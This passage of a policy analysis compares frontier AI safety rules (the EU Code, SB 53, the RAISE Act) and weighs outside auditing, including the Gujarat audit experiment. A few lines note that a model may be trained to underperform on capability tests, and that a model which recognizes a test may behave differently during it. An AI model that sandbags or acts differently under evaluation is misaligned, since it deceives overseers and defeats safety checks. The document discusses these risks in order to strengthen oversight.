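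| Date fixed | Before release, but the developer can update it | The developer can change it and publish its reasons within 30 days |

By this count, the Code addresses seven parts to some degree, and SB 53 and the Forum's brief each address five. None specifies any part as exactly as the illustration does.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The Code is strongest on how to test. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers must give the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check whether they would have graded the answers the same way.

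The Code is weaker on what counts as a pass. Developers must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, but they can express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk to accept, but that setting the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. A fixed cutoff date for changes would be stronger protection, because the Code allows updates and doesn't rule them out once testing has begun. A developer must record how and why it changed its framework, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

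The Code's glossary defines some terms more precisely than others. It specifies a team size, a period and a budget for the outside attackers a developer should expect, in nearly the same terms as RAND's third security level. But it defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Two experts could accept that definition and still disagree about whether a test qualifies.

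The Code exempts developers from its security commitment for any model less capable than one anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But this baseline also moves as open models improve, so developers can leave increasingly capable models without these protections.

OpenAI's experience suggests that requiring companies to set measurable risk levels doesn't guarantee that they will. The Code requires such levels for harmful manipulation, such as large-scale election interference. OpenAI's public summary calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and describes no levels, although the full version it gives the AI Office may contain more. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that developers' biology evaluations were still hard to compare because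 their methods, baselines and reporting formats differed. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold.

#### California and New York

SB 53 defines which companies it covers much more precisely than it defines danger. Its full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but developers define their own capability thresholds. Computing power is easy to measure, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls it an imperfect proxy for risk, because developers may be able to build dangerous systems with less of it.

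SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk counts only harm from a single incident. If a model helped with 40 separate attacks that each killed ten people, none would reach the threshold of 50, even though 400 people had died. But the law's partial baseline has an advantage over baselines that rise with rivals' models, since a developer can't exclude dangerous information just because another company's chatbot would also provide it.

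New York's RAISE Act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), uses a nearly identical definition with the same figures. Because the two states share a definition, companies don't have to assess the same model against two different scales.

Companies can still change a shared definition when they restate it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas the law also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI gives its figure as an example of severe harm, so it may well count such an attack anyway, but a reader of the framework alone couldn't be sure.

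Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by using "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, but readers then can't compare the policy's conclusions with the law's threshold of 50 victims.

### How the law treats a vague promise

Unlike the voluntary Code, the AI Act is binding. Its duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes discussions with developers as its first choice, with fines and recalls available if those fail. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24.

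New York is still preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced an enforcement team in November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists the fines and notes that a similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
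|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the voluntary Code | In force and enforceable | 3% of global annual turnover |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Forum briefs, STREAM, AILuminate, ISO 42001, NIST framework | Voluntary | None |

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but violations are harder to prove when the framework is vague. Suppose two companies each release a model that makes novices 2.3 times as likely to succeed at a dangerous task. The first company had promised to delay any model that doubled novices' success rate. The second had promised "appropriate" measures if its model gave novices "significant" help. California could easily prove that the first company broke its promise, but the second could argue that it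 had kept its own.

The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. It is fair to protect honest mistakes, but a loose criterion has several reasonable readings, so the exception protects a wider range of verdicts.

The $1 million fine alone probably doesn't explain much vague wording. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. A large company may worry more about lawsuits and embarrassment, which are also easier to avoid with a vague promise.

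SB 53 gives voluntary definitions some legal weight. A framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the industry agreed on a biology specification, each large developer would have to address such standards in its framework, but it wouldn't have to adopt the specification. California could also ask for more detail in frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and other institutions, lists how much detail to require among the state's choices in implementing the law. The paper describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, so the law's loose definitions needn't be permanent.

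### Objections to exact shared definitions

#### Standards go out of date

A specification's tasks and elicitation methods may need to change every year, since a test written for today's models may be useless in two. A company can keep the same description of the attacker and the same tolerance for risk for much longer. The baseline is harder to settle. The Forum observes that tying it to a fixed year prevents it from shifting, but may become too inflexible as the wider risk changes.

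Regular reviews of the definitions would help if new verdicts could still be compared with earlier ones. Testers could run the old and new versions of a test on the same model, so that readers could see whether a change in the verdict came from the model or the test. SB 53 provides for yearly reviews from 2027, but only of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, not of its definition of "catastrophic risk".

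#### Developers train for fixed tests

If developers know the questions on a harmlessness test, they can train a model to refuse those and still leave it unsafe on others. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing how they write the questions and keeping some questions secret, as MLCommons does. Suppose a model gives harmless answers to 99% of the public questions but only 96% of equally difficult secret ones. It fails four times as often on questions its developer hasn't seen, which suggests the developer trained for the test.

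The objection applies less to tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer that trained its model to do well on a laboratory trial would make the model look more dangerous, and probably make it more dangerous. Training a model to do badly on the test is a real concern, but a secret set of tasks would help detect that as well.

Shared tests could also lead every developer to miss the same danger. Separate tests are harder to compare, but one company might notice something the others overlooked. Developers should therefore keep their own tests alongside the shared ones. The Code already requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior.

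#### Published details could help attackers

An attacker could learn from the exact biology tasks which steps matter most, and could use details of elicitation to get more out of a model. Publishing the other parts of the specification, such as the baseline, the grader's qualifications or the cut-off, would give an attacker little help.

A developer could publish those parts and give the rest only to regulators and approved testers. SB 53 already lets developers remove text that would endanger public safety if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret part before testing, to show later that the text hadn't changed. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing useful about a long document but would no longer match if anyone altered the text.

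#### Agreement may produce the weakest version

Companies agree most easily on wording that doesn't require any of them to change what they do. The Forum's members agreed that uplift should be "significant" but put off deciding how much that meant. The EU Code was also loosened during drafting. Lexis+ reported that the third draft, in March 2025, removed key performance indicators and gave developers more freedom in how they met the Code's aims. ITPro reported that Meta still refused to sign the final version, arguing that it went far beyond the AI Act, while Google and OpenAI agreed to it. A stricter Code might have lost more companies, though those that don't sign still have to comply with the Act in some other way.

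Negotiation can make a threshold stricter. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the final figure, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. But that draft also would have required audits in the future, and the final law does not.

A weak shared specification would still be useful if companies treated it as a minimum. If the industry could agree only on a limit of tripling novices' success rate, a more cautious company could keep its own limit of doubling and report both verdicts. But regulators and customers might accept the shared verdict as proof of safety, which would leave the cautious company with little to gain from the stricter test.

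## Having outsiders write the specification and do the grading

Even if developers agreed on a shared specification, each could still run its own tests, interpret its own scores and decide how to respond. Outsiders could take over some or all of this work, and how much they would reduce favorable self-grading depends on which parts they took over.

### Four jobs for an outsider

An outsider can write the criterion, run the test, check the developer's reasoning or enforce the result.

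| Job | Looseness it removes | Looseness it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criterion | The developer can't pick vague words, a convenient baseline or a cut-off its model will pass | The developer can still test weakly or read the results generously |
| Running the test | The developer can't choose the prompts, the number of attempts or the graders | The developer still decides what the score means |
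| Checking the reasoning | The developer can't hide a gap between its evidence and its conclusion | If the criterion is vague, the reviewer can call a verdict poorly supported but can't show that it is wrong |
| Enforcing the result | The developer can't treat its response as optional | The enforcer needs a criterion clear enough to prove that someone broke it |

Driver licensing involves all four jobs. The government writes the standard, an examiner grades the driving test, a supervisor can review the examiner's marking, and the police stop people who drive without a license. If learners could write their own standard, even a very strict examiner wouldn't keep many bad drivers off the road.

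An outsider who only runs tests does not control the verdict. OpenAI rated Astra Critical although its outside tester, Irregular, had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Another developer could overrule its tester to give a more lenient rating.

### Auditing a company against its own words

The company discussed earlier promised "appropriate" measures if its model gave novices "significant" help, and the model made them 2.3 times as likely to succeed. If a committee there met, decided that this wasn't significant and recorded its reasons, an auditor would have to conclude that the company had followed its framework. The auditor may think the help was significant but has no text to cite against the company.

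In the earlier example, keeping the most favorable of five defensible readings raised the chance of a wrong pass from 20% to 67%. An auditor who rejects only indefensible readings would leave that chance at 67%. It would fall back to 20% if the auditor chose the reading or required the developer to name one before testing. Auditors therefore need some authority over what the safety criteria mean, as well as access to the records.

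Financial auditors are in a stronger position because they check a company's accounts against standards that another body wrote. If the company could define "profit" itself, it would rarely fail an audit.

Checking a company against its own rules still catches some problems. An auditor who asked whether Anthropic's bioweapon filters were switched on for every group of users might have found the gap for contractors months earlier. Anthropic commissions a review of this kind about once a year, and its policy says the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can check whether Anthropic published a report on time, but isn't meant to judge whether the report's conclusion was right.

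### Who does these jobs now

#### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has been building a team to design and run evaluations since November 2023, according to its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads tests of early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, under an agreement described in GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Neither institute sells models, so both have less reason than a developer to want a model to pass.

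The US government has also written a framework for vetting models before release, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish it. Participation is voluntary, and only the companies that might take part would know the details. In a September coalition letter, the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the president to release the framework. Secrecy can keep dangerous details from attackers, but developers who see the framework can still train their models for the test. The public can't tell whether the government's criteria are any more exact than the developers' own.

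#### METR and other private evaluators

Private evaluators mostly run tests and check reasoning. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them internally. About 166 came from outside, and the same few organizations appear repeatedly across developers.

Developers describe outsiders' work as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) writes that outside assessments can "confirm evaluations or claims" and complement internal teams' assessments of both capabilities and mitigations. In this account, the outsider confirms a claim that the developer has already worded.

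#### External review at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy has the most detailed rules for outside review of a developer's reasoning. The company must obtain a full review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is loosely defined, and Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so whether the review is compulsory depends on the company's own judgment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, whatever Anthropic decides about the threshold.

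Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust has to approve them. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in the company, and the people involved can't have family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with AI developers.

Reviewers receive an almost complete report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including their opinion of what it removed from the public version. They can publish anything except confidential information, and METR's blunt review of the August report suggests that reviewers will use that freedom. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, whatever the reviewers conclude.

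#### Auditors under the White House accord

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord the companies signed with the administration in September had set no dates.

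Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company should have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by January 31, 2027, and aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor might check, which each company will write itself. An auditor hired early could help the company write better standards, but would then be checking rules it had helped write.

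#### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Compulsory audits have an advantage over voluntary ones because developers can't skip them when they expect poor results.

How much the audits correct developers' favorable grading of themselves will depend on the standard the auditors use. California's SB 53 leaves developers to write their own frameworks, and Ziosi and colleagues count the Illinois law among those it inspired. If the auditors mainly check whether a developer followed its framework, they will find violations but can do little about vague commitments.

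The table shows who does each job under these arrangements. It omits the EU's AI Office, which can enforce the AI Act against developers that still choose their own risk tiers.

| Arrangement | Writes the criterion | Runs the tests | Checks the reasoning | Can enforce a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government vetting | Government, unpublished | CAISI leads | Government | Nobody formally, since taking part is voluntary |
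| External review at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic | Reviewers Anthropic selects with the trust's approval | Nobody outside |
| White House accord | Each company | Mostly each company | An auditor the company hires | Nobody outside |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Mostly each developer | Mostly each developer | Independent auditor | The state |

#### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would give outsiders more of the work of writing specifications and grading AI systems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models.

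The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would assign all four jobs to the government. Officials would write the safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test models before even the companies' own staff could use them. The Commerce Secretary could then block a release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than the time between several generations of recent models.

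The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release but have independent verification organizations do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, so the current process may be less voluntary in practice than it is officially. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organizations but contains no binding federal safety standards, so a government that used the act to block a model might have to make the same kind of loose judgment about danger that developers make now.

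In November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led outside body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. He modeled it on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American brokerage firms (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

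*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that the essay prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the talks had already begun when Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, a disagreement covered in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

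The most recent detailed account, from late September, is Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It relays The Information's report that the companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight but dropped that plan after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Nobody had specified the body's enforcement powers.

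The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA, which can fine brokers and ban them from the industry. The planned authority would start without a federal overseer and perhaps without the power to punish anyone, so its main similarity to FINRA would be that the industry runs it.

A body like this could still greatly reduce vague wording. If it defined "significant" uplift as a doubling of novices' success rate, member companies could no longer each choose a definition after seeing their results, and certified auditors could cite the shared one. But the three founders would strongly influence the cut-off, and they know roughly how their own models would score. Meta's opposition also suggests that some large developers might not join.

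### What happens to outsiders' findings

Outside testing does little good if developers ignore what it finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the broadest attempt to check whether developers respond. Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler collected evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They looked for public evidence that developers had acted on the findings.

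| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 (14%) |
| Of these, findings without one | 154 (86%) |

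A finding counted as adverse only if it was empirical and pointed to something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. The researchers found some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

#### What counts as a response

The study counts a response only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. If a company fixes its filter two days after an evaluator reports a jailbreak but announces only that it has "improved our safeguards", the study doesn't count the fix as a response.

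Companies may therefore have ignored fewer than 86% of the findings. A developer may keep quiet about a fix because the details would help attackers or because its lawyers worry about admitting a fault. It may also have found the same problem itself. If companies silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, they acted on 102 of the 179 in total, or 57%. The public evidence is also consistent with a much lower or higher figure.

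The sample could make companies look worse or better than they are. Some evaluators report a problem privately and never publish it once the company has fixed it, so those fixes don't appear in the study. Some companies can also edit or veto what an evaluator publishes, so some unresolved problems may be missing too. "Proportionate" is also a matter of degree, so two researchers could disagree about whether a small change to a filter was enough of a response to a serious jailbreak.

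The study does establish that the public usually can't verify a company's response. It compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and concluded that formal rules for responding, fixing problems and following up would make companies more consistent. American transport safety has such a rule. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, even if it refuses.

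A similar rule for AI would take little effort and wouldn't require anyone to agree on a threshold first. Each developer would have to state within a fixed time whether it accepted an outside finding, what it had changed and who had checked the change. It could give sensitive details only to a regulator. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, wants to go further and require developers to fix deficiencies. Outside testers, she argues, "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

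### The Gujarat experiment

Developers usually choose which outsiders to let in, and some developers pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested how much this matters for auditors of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

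The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Separate technical staff repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
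- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

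Better auditing improved the regulator's information and also led plants to pollute less. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The most polluting plants made most of the reductions.

The experiment mostly tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements.

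### Who should choose and pay AI evaluators

Under the White House accord, each company will hire its own auditor, as companies did under Gujarat's old system. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this arrangement can produce false reassurance even when the auditors are qualified and the law sets a precise limit.

In an AI version of the new system, large developers could pay into a shared fund according to their revenue. An independent body would choose an evaluator by lottery from a list of qualified candidates and pay a fixed fee, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. If the first evaluator had skewed ten results in the developer's favor, the second team would have about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those tests (1 − 0.8^10).

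Access may matter more than money to AI evaluators. Even a nonprofit that takes no fee needs the developer to invite it back, because it can't test an unreleased model otherwise. A central pool wouldn't remove this pressure unless developers also had to give access to whichever evaluator the lottery chose.

#### Why Gujarat's reform wouldn't transfer easily

The repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because the law set a numerical limit. When the second reading was far above the limit and the auditor's was just below it, the regulator had good reason to doubt the auditor. If two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model gives "significant" help, the disagreement doesn't show that either of them was lenient. A similar check on AI evaluations would therefore need an exact specification first, at least for the parts the second team repeats.

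Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke the limit, including by closing them, so sending it accurate reports gave the plants a reason to clean up. Most AI evaluators instead send their findings to the developer and the public.

Finally, a lottery needs enough candidates. If only two organizations can test whether a model helps with virology, a developer will soon have worked with both, and each will expect to work with that developer again. Many firms could take the standard measurements that Gujarat's auditors took, but AI evaluators specialize, so a lottery might also send a cybersecurity company to judge a biology trial.

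#### Rivals as testers

Elon Musk has proposed that leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and the computing power, and they gain nothing from passing a competitor's dangerous model. But they might fail a safe one to delay it, or grade each other leniently because each will soon be graded in turn. Developers would also be reluctant to show an unreleased model to the companies most able to copy it. Rivals could usefully suggest attacks for a neutral evaluator to run, since the evaluator can check whether an attack works.

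### The limits of outside evaluation

#### Access and time

Outsiders' access limits what they can evaluate. An evaluator who can only send a model messages can test how it responds, but checking a safeguard argument also requires monitoring records, internal test results and interviews with staff. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that METR, Apollo Research and CAISI lack the time and model access for rigorous tests. Evaluators don't depend on developers for access to openly available models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement, while METR's evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models were partnerships with the developers.

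Some companies have begun to give outsiders much more access. Anthropic's chief executive has called for embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and OpenAI supports the idea of requiring them by law. This would help most in checking the developer's reasoning, because evaluators could look for evidence that the company hadn't selected for them. But Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure such access produces useful results. Even with this access, evaluators could still lack an agreed criterion to apply.

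Each extra person who can see model weights or safety records increases the risk of a leak, and staff who answer evaluators' questions have less time for other safety work. Developers can make leaks less likely by letting evaluators work on the company's own systems and by dividing sensitive material among them.

Evaluators also need time before release, when a bad result can still change the decision. METR had ten business days for its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, but a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices takes months. Anthropic's policy allows the reviewers to finish after the company has acted, because the 30 days begin only when they receive the report. Anthropic says it may later require them to finish before the board's review.

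#### Dependence and expertise

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some outside evaluators receive money from developers they help evaluate. The rest of the funding comes mostly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. An evaluator with philanthropic funding doesn't depend on a developer's fees, but if a few donors support most of the field, evaluators may share assumptions and miss the same dangers.

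*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI's side of the debate, argues that evaluation organizations aren't independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof from the companies to outsiders, who must demonstrate danger. The second complaint is sound when a framework treats a model as safe until a test shows otherwise. It applies much less if the specification counts unclear results as a fail, because the developer then has to supply the evidence. METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that evaluators who work closely with a company don't always protect it.

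Few people have the necessary skills, and they often move between the organizations that regulate, evaluate and build AI. Since working on the report by Ziosi and colleagues, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, and nothing suggests that they influenced the report. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it, even if someone else pays the evaluator's salary. A waiting period between evaluating a company and joining it would reduce this problem, though it could discourage people from becoming evaluators.

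#### Immature tests

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing risk reports and calls its own approach an experiment. The subtitle of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also presents rigorous outside assessment as something to work toward.

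Test methods can fall behind the models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations prompted models as a chatbot user would. Such tests can miss what a model does when it works for hours with tools and copies of itself. A model that recognizes a test can also behave differently during it, just as a factory can run its filters on inspection day and switch them off afterwards.

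Having an outsider run a weak test doesn't make the test stronger. If a test gives a reassuring result for 60% of dangerous models when the developer runs it correctly, it will do the same when METR runs it correctly. Readers may trust the result more because an independent organization signed it, so the outsider also needs the freedom to reject the test or report that nobody can yet tell whether the model is dangerous.
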